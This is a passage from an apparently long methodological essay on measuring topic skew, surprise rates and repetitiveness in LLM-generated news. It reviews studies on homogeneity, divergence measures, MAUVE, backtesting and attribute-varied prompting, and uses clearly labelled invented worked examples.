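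Telling the model the right rate of surprises may not be enough. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) and *Failure to Mix* (2025) both report that models often can't sample from probabilities they can describe. *Failure to Mix* asked five models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and the number of 1s varied less than it would by chance. When the requested probability was 10%, sequences of ten answers usually contained exactly one 1, whereas chance would produce exactly one in only 39% of sequences and none in 35%. A generator with the same habit might put one surprise in every batch of ten headlines, which would get the average right but never produce a batch with no surprises or with several.

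The size of surprises matters as well as their number. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked models for human heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but their answers had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 6 cm. Even at 6 cm, if the heights still followed a bell curve, the share of people more than 20 cm from the average would fall from 4.6% to about 0.09%. No model passed the tests for the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. If models treat the severity of wars, crashes and epidemics in the same way, their news will include disasters but hardly any enormous ones. However, heights are very different from such events, and none of these studies used news.

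### Why the argument may not hold for news

The argument works best for questions with a known set of answers, such as who wins an election. Much surprising news is about events that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a bridge collapse. A collapse is very unlikely for any particular bridge on any particular day, but newspapers report collapses and not the days when nothing happens. A model trained on newspapers therefore has many collapses in its training data and may write about them readily. It could even write about too many, because reported events are far more dramatic than events in general.

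There are also reasons to expect too few surprises. Zhu and Griffiths observed that models tended not to predict disasters and convictions, and some pipelines, such as *Time-R1*, prompt the generator to avoid unlikely scenarios. Finding out which effect is larger would require counting surprises in both generated and real news.

The count needs to cover many months because real shocks are correlated. A bank failure makes other bank failures, resignations and emergency laws more likely. In an invented example, each of the 100 events has a 2% chance in nine months out of ten and a 32% chance in the tenth. The average chance is still 5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%), so the expected number of surprises per month is still five. But a normal month now has about two surprises and a crisis month about 32, and the chance of a month with none rises from 0.6% to about 12%. A single generated month without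 surprises would then be weak evidence of a skew, but three years without a crisis would be much stronger.

A shock also changes the coverage that follows. After a flood, a county's vote on its flood barrier becomes urgent, and stories about insurance, housing and the council's budget all mention the flood. Generated news could therefore contain a realistic number of surprises, whether sampled by the model or added later by a researcher, and still be unrealistic if none of the next day's stories mentioned them.

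### Repetition within and between models

The evidence on variety is much stronger than the evidence on event surprise. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses to each request from every model. They then calculated how similar each pair of responses was using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Identical texts score 1.

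In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. With a sampling method designed to increase diversity, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses. These came from about eight models on average, though all 50 could have come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas.

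It is harder to say how far these scores exceed normal human repetition. Random pairs from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs were responses to different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe this range only as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. Fifty people who each described the same phone case in two or three sentences would also produce similar texts.

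The study supports the earlier suspicion that 200 identical requests for news would return the same few stories. It also suggests that pooling headlines from several models may add less variety than a researcher would hope. But it doesn't show that those stories would be predictable, since 50 versions of the same unexpected assassination would score as highly as 50 versions of the same budget meeting. And a pipeline that changes the date, place and news desk in every prompt should produce more varied output than these results imply.

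### Does the repetition begin in the base model?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used the same 100 requests to find out when models become repetitive. They tested two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. Responses were already very similar after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, with average similarities above 0.7 for most requests. Preference tuning and the later training on checkable tasks raised similarity only modestly. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform answers from one stage to the next.

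Fine-tuning could have created the repetition or brought out a tendency that the base model already had. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the researchers expected for those topics. The model still developed a preferred comparison for every topic except hope, where its answers were more varied.

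They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the comparison the model already used most, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it was an odd comparison with food, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained it five to seven times.

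The base models could also become repetitive without fine-tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of answers and Qwen3 in 76%.

Using a base model therefore doesn't guarantee variety, and the prompt may matter as much as the model. A prompt that looks like the top of a newspaper page may be safer, because it resembles the plain opening more than the helpful one. The fine-tuning results also suggest that training a generator on one example of a surprising story would change it little, while training it on several copies might only teach it that story.

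These findings fit the earlier evidence that post-training concentrates answers, if its first stage mainly strengthens preferences that already exist. But Fortier and colleagues did not trace the preferences to the pre-training text. In a preliminary analysis, the frequency of a comparison in that text was not enough by itself to predict which comparison would dominate. This is weak evidence against the simplest explanation of topic skew, that models write most about whatever their training data mentions most.

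The fine-tuning experiments used one small model, and those experiments and the base-model tests covered only five metaphor topics. Ordinary news might also be less repetitive than metaphors about time, because a council meeting has no headline as famous as the best-known metaphor for time.

### Rare words in a million poems

A model may be able to write something even if it seldom does. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1,130,888 English poems with 16 models, using 70,680 prompts that covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

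Other habits were specific to one model family. The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma 3 models but in at most 2% of any other model's. Because the models repeated themselves in different ways, these results are more encouraging than those of Jiang and colleagues for a researcher who wants to combine generators.

The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of the rhymes, counting a pair once per poem. In 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. Part of this gap may come from sample size. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more pairs that occur only once or twice. These increase the total number of different pairs, so the top 1% includes more of the common ones. A fairer comparison would draw 1,442 poems at random from each model. Matthews and Hamilton also note that published poets are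 probably unusually creative.

Besides their most common rhymes, the models produced many rare ones. Even the least varied model produced 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other, and the most varied produced 20,077. A reader of a few dozen poems would have missed nearly all of the rare ones.

A generator's news may have a similar tail. If it writes about a royal abdication once in 2,000 headlines, a sample of 200 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model can't produce such a story. A larger sample would contain more of these rare stories, but at the same rate. The poems also can't show whether the rare stories would describe surprising events, because a rare rhyme is an unusual choice of words. The equivalent in news could be an unusual name for a routine meeting.

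### Which new stories last

Real news has an order, and what appears on Monday affects what appears on Tuesday. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, developed a way to measure this with 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. A topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. The researchers then compared each speech with those before and after it:

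- Novelty is a speech's average divergence from the preceding speeches.
- Transience is its average divergence from the following speeches.
- Resonance is novelty minus transience.

A speech has high resonance if it differs from what came before and later speeches resemble it. For a speech with topic shares *s* and another with shares *r*, the divergence is

D(*s* | *r*) = Σ *s*ᵢ log₂(*s*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ).

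In an invented example, the news covers only two topics, floods and budgets. Monday's news is 20% floods and 80% budgets, and a storm reverses the shares on Tuesday. Tuesday's novelty is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits. If Wednesday's news is 60% floods, Tuesday's transience is only about 0.13 bits and its resonance is about 1.07 bits. If Wednesday returns to Monday's mix, transience is 1.2 bits and resonance is zero. Tuesday is equally novel in both cases, but its resonance is higher in the first because floods are still the main topic on Wednesday.

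In the parliament, more novel speeches tended to have more resonance. Radicals such as Robespierre scored high on both, while prominent conservatives kept debates on existing subjects and still influenced what came next.

Nielbo, Baglini and colleagues (2021), in *News Information Decoupling*, applied a version of the method to the front pages of four Danish newspapers. Before Denmark's first Covid-19 case, resonance rose by an average of 0.56 for each unit of novelty. Some of that slope is arithmetic, because the formula for resonance includes novelty. If novelty and transience vary equally, the slope is 1 minus their correlation, so it is positive unless they are perfectly correlated. The slope for the same articles in shuffled order would be a better baseline than zero for testing whether new stories last.

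The pandemic then weakened the link. Between the first case and the lockdown, novelty fell, resonance rose and the slope approached zero. *When no news is bad news* (Nielbo, Haestrup and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, tested six newspapers. In *Politiken*, average novelty fell from 0.27 before the lockdown to 0.15 during it, then rose to 0.26 afterwards. Three other broadsheets showed smaller drops, while the two tabloids showed no such pattern.

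One of the greatest shocks in decades lowered the novelty score because each day's news resembled the previous day's. Low novelty in a generated stream could therefore mean either that nothing happened or that a catastrophe took over the coverage. The pattern over time can help distinguish the two, since a catastrophe should make novelty drop and later recover.

Dutch newspapers also show the difference between a surprising event and a lasting change in the news. Wevers, Kostkan and Nielbo (2021), in *Event Flow*, examined the front pages of ten papers from 1950 to 1995. They argue that comparing a page with a fixed window of neighbouring pages is sensitive to outliers and can hide seasonal patterns. Instead, they compared two-week blocks of front pages at different distances before and after an event, and found five typical patterns. The moon landing was scheduled, yet it drew attention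 for days before and after. The 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion shocked people but left no clear signal.

The method can also attribute the effect of one event to another. A summit of world leaders made it look as if attention had been growing before the Chilean earthquake of May 1960. Wevers and colleagues also list the fall of Saigon, which happened in April 1975, under 25 July 1969, four days after their date for the moon landing. If they used that date in the analysis, their result for Saigon mostly describes the moon landing.

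A generated collection needs dates and some continuity before these measures are informative. If a model writes every headline in a separate call, no story can influence the next one, and any resonance will come from chance or from trends in the prompts. A researcher could test for continuity by calculating the scores, shuffling the dates, and calculating them again. If the results are about the same, the stream has no lasting storylines. The pipeline in *NeoQA*, which builds each event on the previous ones, should do better on this test, but a stream made from only a few of its timelines might have too much continuity.

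### Scoring surprise with old forecasts

Forecasts made at the time give the probability of an event before it happened, which none of the measures above does. Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments have published probabilities for thousands of elections, court rulings, wars and economic figures. If forecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. An outcome they gave 5% scores 4.3 bits, and one they gave 95% scores 0.07.

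A researcher can compare a generator with reality by running a backtest, which involves generating news for a past month after the generator's cutoff. The researcher collects the questions that were open before that month and closed during it, then scores the real outcomes and the generated ones. If five of the 100 events with a 5% chance happened, the real outcomes would average about 0.29 bits. A generator that always picked the likelier outcome would average 0.07 bits. If the generated outcomes scored higher than the real ones, the generator would be reporting too many surprises.

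The forecasts should all be made the same length of time before the outcome, such as one week, because a resignation that seemed unlikely in January may be almost certain the night before it happens. The probability also depends on how the question is worded. "A large earthquake somewhere in the world this month" is close to certain, while "a large earthquake near Lisbon this month" is very unlikely, and the same news story could count as either.

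Many generated stories will not contain the answer to any of the questions. For example, a story headlined "Jury begins deliberations in fraud trial" does not give the verdict. The researcher could ask the generator for a story about each question's outcome, but that would test how it resolves known uncertainties rather than which events it selects. Old forecasts also don't cover surprises that nobody thought to ask about. There was probably no forecast for the shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, and there are none for most local stories.

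A language model could estimate the missing probabilities, provided that its training data ends before the events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models forecast much better when the outcome falls before their training cutoff. A model trained on reports of the shooting would probably rate it as less surprising than it was, but its training data would contain no reports of an invented shooting in generated news. The comparison would then make generated news look too surprising, or hide a shortage of surprises. A model trained before a surprising real event may also rate a true report of it as doubtful.

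For routine local stories, past records may be enough to estimate how surprising an event is. If county councils postponed 15 of their last 100 scheduled votes on large projects, a first estimate of the probability of the flood barrier delay is 15%, or 2.7 bits of surprise. The probability should be higher if a second contractor has just withdrawn, as in the headline.

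## How can a generated corpus be compared with real news?

Comparing the topic mix of a generated collection with that of real news takes six steps:

1. Bring both collections to the same format, length and language.
2. Remove duplicates from both by the same rule.
3. Label the topic of every item with a single classifier.
4. Correct the resulting shares for the classifier's errors.
5. Calculate how far apart the two sets of shares are.
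6. Check that distance against the noise floor, the distance between two samples of real news.

The same steps work for tone, with sentiment labels in place of topic labels. Measuring event surprise also requires probabilities estimated before each event. The researcher needs to choose a suitable reference corpus before making any of these comparisons.

### Making the collections comparable

Generated headlines should be compared with real headlines, and full articles with full articles, because a classifier has much less to go on in eight words than in 800. Hanley and Durumeric (2023) controlled for length in *Machine-Made Media*, where they trained a detector for machine-written news and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Machine-written articles tend to be shorter, so the detector could have learned to rely on length alone. To prevent this, they trained it on articles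 of similar length, with medians of 210 words for machine text and 224 for human text. Before running it on the news sites, they removed web addresses, HTML tags and boilerplate, kept only English articles, and dropped everything under 1,000 characters (about 140 words).

Dropping short texts makes sense for a detector, which is unreliable on them, but it could distort a topic count. Match results, market reports and weather warnings are often short, so a minimum length would remove a larger share of the articles on those subjects. Cutting every article to its first 100 words keeps the short ones. The researcher should also delete dates and the names of outlets, because a classifier could label a story as science fiction if it contains "2029".

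A page that a crawler saved twice is a technical error, but a headline that a generator wrote 60 times is part of the skew. In a hypothetical collection of 200 generated headlines, 80 are about technology, and 60 of those are the same sentence about chip makers' shares. Technology's share is 40% before removing duplicates and 15% afterwards (21 of 141). The first figure is technology's share of what the model under test would receive if given the whole collection, and the second is its share of the distinct headlines the generator produced. Both are worth reporting, along with the number of duplicates in each collection.

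### Correcting the shares for labelling errors

Hanley and Durumeric also trained a topic classifier on about 79,000 labelled articles in eight categories and applied it to both human-written and machine-written articles. On mainstream sites, the odds that an article was about business were 1.53 times as high for machine-written articles as for human-written ones, and the odds that it was about technology were 0.66 times as high. This is a rare measurement of topics in both kinds of news, but it isn't evidence of which topics models tend to produce, because the sites decided which subjects to automate.

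The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many true cases it finds, was 0.819 on articles it had not seen. Hanley and Durumeric describe no correction of the topic shares for the remaining errors. For a single topic, the correction is simple. If *r* is the share of true technology stories that the classifier detects and *f* is the share of other stories that it wrongly labels as technology, then

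true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *r* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the measured technology share would be 8.75% for a real collection whose true share is 5%, and 35% for a synthetic one whose true share is 40%. The formula recovers the true shares. Without it, the gap would appear to be about 26 percentage points instead of 35. With several topics, the researcher builds a table of how often each true topic receives each label and solves for all the shares together.

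The correction depends on accurate error rates. If *f* were 3%, the corrected technology share of the real news would be 7.5%, and if *f* were 7%, it would be 2.4%. The synthetic share would stay between 38% and 42%. Rare topics therefore need the most checking by hand.

Detector errors can distort estimates of how quickly the share of machine-written news is growing. Hanley and Durumeric's detector flagged 1.07% of all articles in January 2022 and 1.78% in May 2023, a relative increase of 66%. They had set its threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on human-written articles from 2015. If that rate held for the news sites and the detector found 97.2% of machine-written articles, as it did in their main tests, the corrected shares would be about 0.07% and 0.81%, an elevenfold increase. With the 0.7% false-positive rate from those main tests, the corrected shares would be 0.38% and 1.12%,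 a threefold increase.

Either way, most of the articles flagged in January 2022 would be human-written, so a topic breakdown of them would partly describe human writing that resembles machine text, such as formulaic market reports. Hanley and Durumeric call their absolute percentages rough estimates and think the true figures are probably higher, because their approach was conservative and heavily edited machine text is hard to detect. That is a reasonable point about missed articles, but it doesn't address the human-written articles that are still flagged.

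On the average misinformation site, the detector flagged only 0.39% of articles that month. Subtracting a false-positive rate of 1% would give a negative share, so the false-positive rate on those sites must have been below 1%. As with the emotion labels, a researcher should therefore calculate *r* and *f* separately for real and generated news, by hand-labelling a few hundred items from each without knowing which collection each item comes from.

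### Two distances and one worked example

Total variation distance, the measure that Jang and colleagues used for random choices, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If *P* is the real topic mix and *Q* the synthetic one,

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ|.

The total variation distance between the topic mixes of two corpora is the share of stories in one that would have to change topic for its mix to match the other's. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no topic in common.

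Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each mix with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2. It uses the same formula as the novelty scores for parliamentary speeches, D(*P* | *M*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P* | *M*) + ½ D(*Q* | *M*).

The divergence also ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If someone picks one of the two collections by a fair coin flip and draws a story from it, the divergence is the average amount of information that the story's topic gives about which collection it came from. It compares *P* and *Q* with their average rather than with each other because D(*P* | *Q*) is infinite if the generator never writes about a topic that real news contains.

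The table works through an invented case with four topics. "Local" here means local stories that don't fit the other three categories.

| Topic | Real | Synthetic | Contribution to TV | Contribution to JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 30% | 25% | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Business | 20% | 25% | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Local | 45% | 10% | 0.175 | 0.087 |
| Technology | 5% | 40% | 0.175 | 0.112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

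Two-fifths of the synthetic stories would have to change topic to match the real mix. Local news and technology account for seven-eighths of the total variation and about 98% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They contribute equally to total variation because both shares are off by 35 percentage points. Technology contributes more to the Jensen-Shannon divergence because its share is eight times too large, while the local share is four and a half times too small. Total variation is better for measuring how many stories would have to change topic, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to a rare topic that has become common.

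Neither total shows the direction of the skew, so the shares should appear alongside it. The result also depends on the choice of categories. If the classifier had no labels for local news or technology and put both under "other", that category would hold 50% of each collection. Total variation would fall from 0.40 to 0.05, and the generated topic mix would look almost the same as the real one.

Shares also have to add up to 100%, so too much of one topic pushes the others down. To see whether technology is simply crowding out the rest, the researcher can leave it out and recalculate:

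| Topic | Real, without technology | Synthetic, without technology |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 32% | 42% |
| Business | 21% | 42% |
| Local | 47% | 17% |

Local news is still far too rare when technology stories are excluded, so its shortage is a separate problem. Politics' share is five points too low in the whole collection but ten points too high among the stories that aren't about technology. Telling this generator to write less about technology would probably produce too much politics and business.

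### How far apart are two samples of real news?

The total variation between two random samples of 200 stories from a newspaper with the real shares above would average about 0.06. With 2,000 stories in each sample, it would average about 0.02. A skew of 0.40 is far above either figure, but a skew of 0.05 in a sample of 200 would be indistinguishable from chance.

To find the noise floor, the researcher draws two samples of real news, the same sizes as the collections in the main comparison, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A synthetic collection that is farther from real news than 95% of the real pairs are from each other is probably skewed. The real samples have to go through the same classifier and correction, because both add noise.

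Comparing random samples of real news from one month measures only sampling error. Real news also changes from month to month, and an election or a war can move the shares by more than chance would. Comparing different months, or the same month in different years, therefore gives a higher floor for the difference to expect between two sets of real news. The floor from random samples of November 2025 is enough to test whether generated news for that month differs from what the papers printed. Testing whether the generated news would also be unusual among real months in general requires the higher floor, as does any comparison where the researcher has no real news for the date in question.

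The calculation assumes that stories are independent, but generated stories often aren't. The articles in *NeoQA*, for example, belong to 15 storylines. Sampling whole storylines gives a more reliable estimate than sampling single articles. Sampling whole days or weeks does the same for real news, because one disaster can fill a page for a week.

### Training a classifier to tell the collections apart

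Topic labels can miss differences that nobody thought to make a category for. A more general test is to train a classifier on half of the real and half of the synthetic texts, then see how often it correctly identifies the source of the rest. With equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions of the classifier's input. Given only the four topic labels in the example, it would label politics and local news "real" and business and technology "synthetic", and would be right 70% of the time, which is (1 + 0.40)/2.

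A classifier that reads the full text will usually do much better, but often for reasons unrelated to the choice of stories. Quotation marks, dashes or a fixed headline length may be enough to identify generated text, and plenty of style remains after punctuation and formatting are removed. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on classifiers that identify which of five chat models wrote a response, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 95.1% with special characters removed, and 88.9% when the words were also shuffled. A simple model that used only the frequencies of words and phrases reached 85.5%. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models. The study separates models from one another rather than from journalists, but there is little reason to expect generated news to be harder to recognise by its common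 words.

High accuracy also makes the test insensitive to improvements in the corpus. If a classifier recognises 99% of generated articles by their style, correcting the topic mix will hardly change its accuracy.

One way to separate style from content is to have the generator write articles under real headlines, as Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues did. Both collections then cover the same subjects, so a classifier trying to tell real articles from generated ones has to rely mostly on the writing. In an invented example, a classifier is right 80% of the time on these pairs and 90% of the time when the generator chooses its own subjects. The extra ten points would probably come from the choice of stories.

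Another option is to have one language model reduce every real and synthetic item to a plain sentence about what happened, such as "A county postponed a vote on a flood barrier." The classifier then receives only these sentences. Its accuracy on the pairs with shared headlines should fall to nearly 50%, and if it doesn't, the rewriting has left traces of the original style. However, the rewriting model may drop the unusual details that made real stories different from generated ones.

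### MAUVE

MAUVE is a score for the similarity between two collections of text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to capture two kinds of error. A generator can write things that people wouldn't, and it can fail to write things that people do. The calculation works as follows:

1. A language model turns each real and generated text into an embedding.
2. A clustering program sorts all the embeddings together into groups, 500 by default.
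3. The share of real texts in each group gives a distribution *P*, and the share of generated texts gives *Q*.
4. For many weights λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q* and calculates D(*Q* | *R*) and D(*P* | *R*). The first grows when the generator writes texts that are rare in the real collection, and the second when it neglects texts that are common there.
5. The program rescales these pairs of values and plots them as a curve. The area under the curve is the score, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for very different ones.

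The average of the two values at λ = ½ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. MAUVE therefore resembles the four-topic calculation, but a program finds the groups and the score covers every mixture rather than one.

In tests with GPT-2, an early language model, always taking the most probable token produced repetitive text and scored 0.02. Ordinary sampling scored 0.88, and sampling without the least likely tokens scored 0.94. People also rated the last method above ordinary sampling. On generated news, the scores agreed closely with how easily a trained classifier could detect the text (rank correlation of 0.96).

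These results show that MAUVE can rank generators by writing quality, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect a topic skew. In the main experiments, each generated text continued the opening of a real one, which largely fixed its subject. When the subject isn't fixed, the score should reflect a topic skew if MAUVE's clusters group texts by topic. If they group texts by style, a generated corpus could score badly even with the same topic shares as real news. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher should read a sample of texts from the clusters where the real and generated shares differ most.

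The scores also fell as the generated texts became longer, which is another reason to match lengths first. The comparison also needs many texts. If all 500 clusters were equally common, two samples of 200 real headlines would have a total variation of about 0.72 by chance alone. With 5,000 texts in each sample, the number of generations in the MAUVE experiments, the figure would still be about 0.18. Using fewer clusters reduces this noise but merges different kinds of story. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives this trade-off formally. For *k* clusters and *n* texts, its upper bound on the expected error of a related score has one term that grows with *k*/*n* and another, proportional to 1/*k*, that shrinks as the number of clusters increases.

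The choice of embedding affects what the score can detect. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2's embeddings with averages of older word embeddings, the ranking of generators barely changed (a correlation of 0.993). But the averages ignore word order, so "City sues contractor" and "Contractor sues city" get the same embedding. This would matter for a study of events, though it may not matter much for a study of topics.

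A single average, such as how predictable each collection is to a language model, can miss large differences in quality. In the 2021 experiments, researchers built texts that began with random tokens and then continued in a way that matched the average predictability of human writing. The texts matched human text almost perfectly on that measure, but they were very poor and scored only 0.06 on MAUVE.

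### Precision and recall in embedding space

Precision and recall, two measures from research on generated images, are meant to separate implausible stories from missing ones, which a single score can't do. The method draws a sphere around each real text in embedding space, reaching as far as that text's *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real texts that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated texts. A generator that wrote only believable technology stories should have high precision and low recall.

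Both measures can miss skew because they depend mainly on whether a region of the space is covered at all, and only slightly on how many texts are in it. In the four-topic example, the generator writes some stories of every kind. Its local stories are few and probably far apart, so the spheres around them are large and could contain most of the real local stories. Precision and recall could both be high even though local news makes up 10% of the generated stories instead of 45%.

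The measures also behaved strangely on text when Pillutla and colleagues tested them for the 2022 paper. Precision was higher for smaller GPT-2 models than for larger ones, and it rose as texts grew longer, although longer generated texts are usually worse. Unrestricted sampling, which should give the most varied text, scored as the most human-like. The trends were the same for values of *k* from 1 to 25. The researchers used older models, and newer embeddings might work better, but the measures need to be tested on collections with a known skew before anyone relies on them for news. For example, a researcher could remove three-quarters of the local stories from a real sample and see whether recall falls.

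### Backtests and the AvgMaxSim score

The comparisons so far need real news from the same period as the generated news. No real news exists yet for a date in 2029, so the researcher has to backtest on past months.

*Time-R1* contains a backtest of this kind. Eight models each wrote news for August 2024 to February 2025 on the eight fixed themes, and the filter for variety kept 40 items a month. An embedding model then compared every generated item with every real New York Times item in the month's test set. The score, AvgMaxSim, is

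AvgMaxSim = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxᵣ sim(*g*ᵢ, *r*),

where *N* is 40, *g*ᵢ is a generated item, *r* is any real item from that month, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In words, the researchers found the closest real story to each generated one and averaged those similarities.

The models' seven-month averages ranged from 47.1% to 48.9%. The project's own 3-billion-parameter model came first with 48.90%, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 came second with 48.81%. This 0.09-point difference is no reason to prefer either model, although *Time-R1* presents the result as a success for the smaller one. DeepSeek-V3's monthly scores ranged from 46.9% to 51.8%, and even the 1.8-point gap between the best and worst models' averages is smaller than the range of most models' monthly scores.

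The study doesn't report how well real stories score against other real stories, so it is hard to say whether 48.9% is good. To estimate that upper limit, a researcher could pick 40 real stories from a month, using the same themes and the same filter for variety, and score them against the month's other real stories. Scoring 40 real stories from the same month of an earlier year against the same set would give a lower comparison point. If the two scores were 60% and 46% (invented figures), 48.9% would be only about a fifth of the way from the old-news score to the current-news score. The set of real stories used for comparison has to stay the same size throughout, because a larger set offers more chances of a close match.

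Even with a ceiling, AvgMaxSim would be a poor measure of skew. A generated story scores high if it resembles any real story from the month, and a generic story has a good chance of doing so. The vague item about AI and technology shares scored 67%, far above the average. Leaving out the month's most important event would not lower the score, because the average covers only generated stories. Averaging over the real stories instead, using the closest generated story for each, would partly fix this.

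It can't show a topic skew here in any case, since the researchers fixed each theme's share.

To backtest topic skew, a researcher would therefore give the generator the same prompt as in the planned evaluation, change only the date to a month well past the generator's last measured break, and let it choose the subjects. The researcher would then measure the skew by using the six-step comparison with that month's real news. Running the same comparison on real news from a year earlier provides a useful baseline. If the year-old news is closer to the target month than the generated news is, the generator has not made the topic mix more realistic.

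Comparing several months of news is better than comparing one, because it averages out unusual events and shows whether the skew grows with distance from the cutoff. In *Time-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 51% for August and September 2024, just after its stated cutoff, and 47% by February. This could mean that stories in its training data were still in the news in the early months. The other models show no comparable decline, so the drop could also be chance.

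Dai and colleagues found stronger evidence that time matters, using another kind of backtest. They had a language model turn later news articles into 31,510 questions about what would happen, then tested how well other models could answer them. Between January 2020 and December 2024, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on yes-or-no questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Because the questions come from real articles, the test measures how well a model predicts outcomes, not which subjects it would write about. Still, a generator with less information about the world of its target date may rely more on its default topics.

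A backtest can only cover the period between a model's training cutoff and the present, which limits what it can establish about the distant future. In October 2026, a generator with training data up to January 2026 has at most eight complete months to test, while an evaluation might use generated news dated 2029. An older model whose data ends in 2023 can be tested over nearly three years, but its skew may differ from that of the generator the researcher wants to use. Running both at least shows whether the older model's skew stays stable as the dates move away from its cutoff. If it changes a lot after the first year, an eight-month backtest of the newer model is weak evidence about its news for 2029.

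## What corrects the skew?

Researchers can try to correct a measured skew by changing the prompt, the sampling method, the model's training or which finished stories they keep. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from work with other aims, such as training classifiers or simulating survey answers. That evidence often shows that a remedy adds variety, but rarely shows whether it makes a collection of news more realistic.

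### Specifying the attributes of each story

The best-documented remedy is AttrPrompt, a method that randomly varies the attributes requested in each prompt. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write examples for training classifiers, including one that sorts New York Times articles into 26 subjects. Their simple prompt named only the subject, such as the federal budget. AttrPrompt also specified a subtopic, continent, writing style and length, which a program drew at random. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and the researchers picked the good ones. Ten subtopics, six continents, five styles and two lengths gave 600 possible combinations per subject.

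A classifier placed 68.01% of the stories from the simple prompt in North America and 0.69% in Africa. With AttrPrompt, the continents had fairly even shares, as expected if each continent is equally likely to be requested and the model follows the prompt. The researchers checked 100 stories by hand and found that ChatGPT had used the requested continent in 96 of them.

An even spread is unrealistic, however, because the real Times articles also leaned heavily towards North America. If the true shares were 70% for North America and 3% for Africa (invented figures), AttrPrompt's 17% for each continent would be further from the newspaper than the simple prompt's output. The largest subject in the real training set also had 357 times as many articles as the smallest, while the generated sets gave every subject equal space. Balance helps a classifier learn rare subjects, which was the purpose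 of the project, but it would give a synthetic newspaper far too many stories about them.

The 68% figure is also approximate. The classifier agreed with human labels on 96% of real articles but only 82% of the simple-prompt articles, many of which had no clear location.

The generator followed its instructions, so a researcher can use the same method to correct skew by replacing the equal probabilities with shares from a reference corpus. *Time-R1* uses a simple version of this, with quotas by news desk.

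Attributes had mixed effects on variety:

| New York Times data | Real articles | Simple prompt | AttrPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, same subject | 0.358 | 0.568 | 0.474 |
| Average similarity, different subjects | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Average similarity, all pairs | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.182 |
| Different words used | 70,800 | 20,600 | 21,400 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on the data | 83.8% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
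| Cost per 1,000 items | none | $0.76 | $1.05 |

AttrPrompt made stories more varied within each subject but more alike across subjects, perhaps because the same few continents and styles recurred in all 26 subjects. Over all pairs of stories, the AttrPrompt collection was the more repetitive of the two. Its vocabulary was still less than a third the size of that of the real news, so the attributes spread the stories over more categories without adding much of the detail of real reporting.

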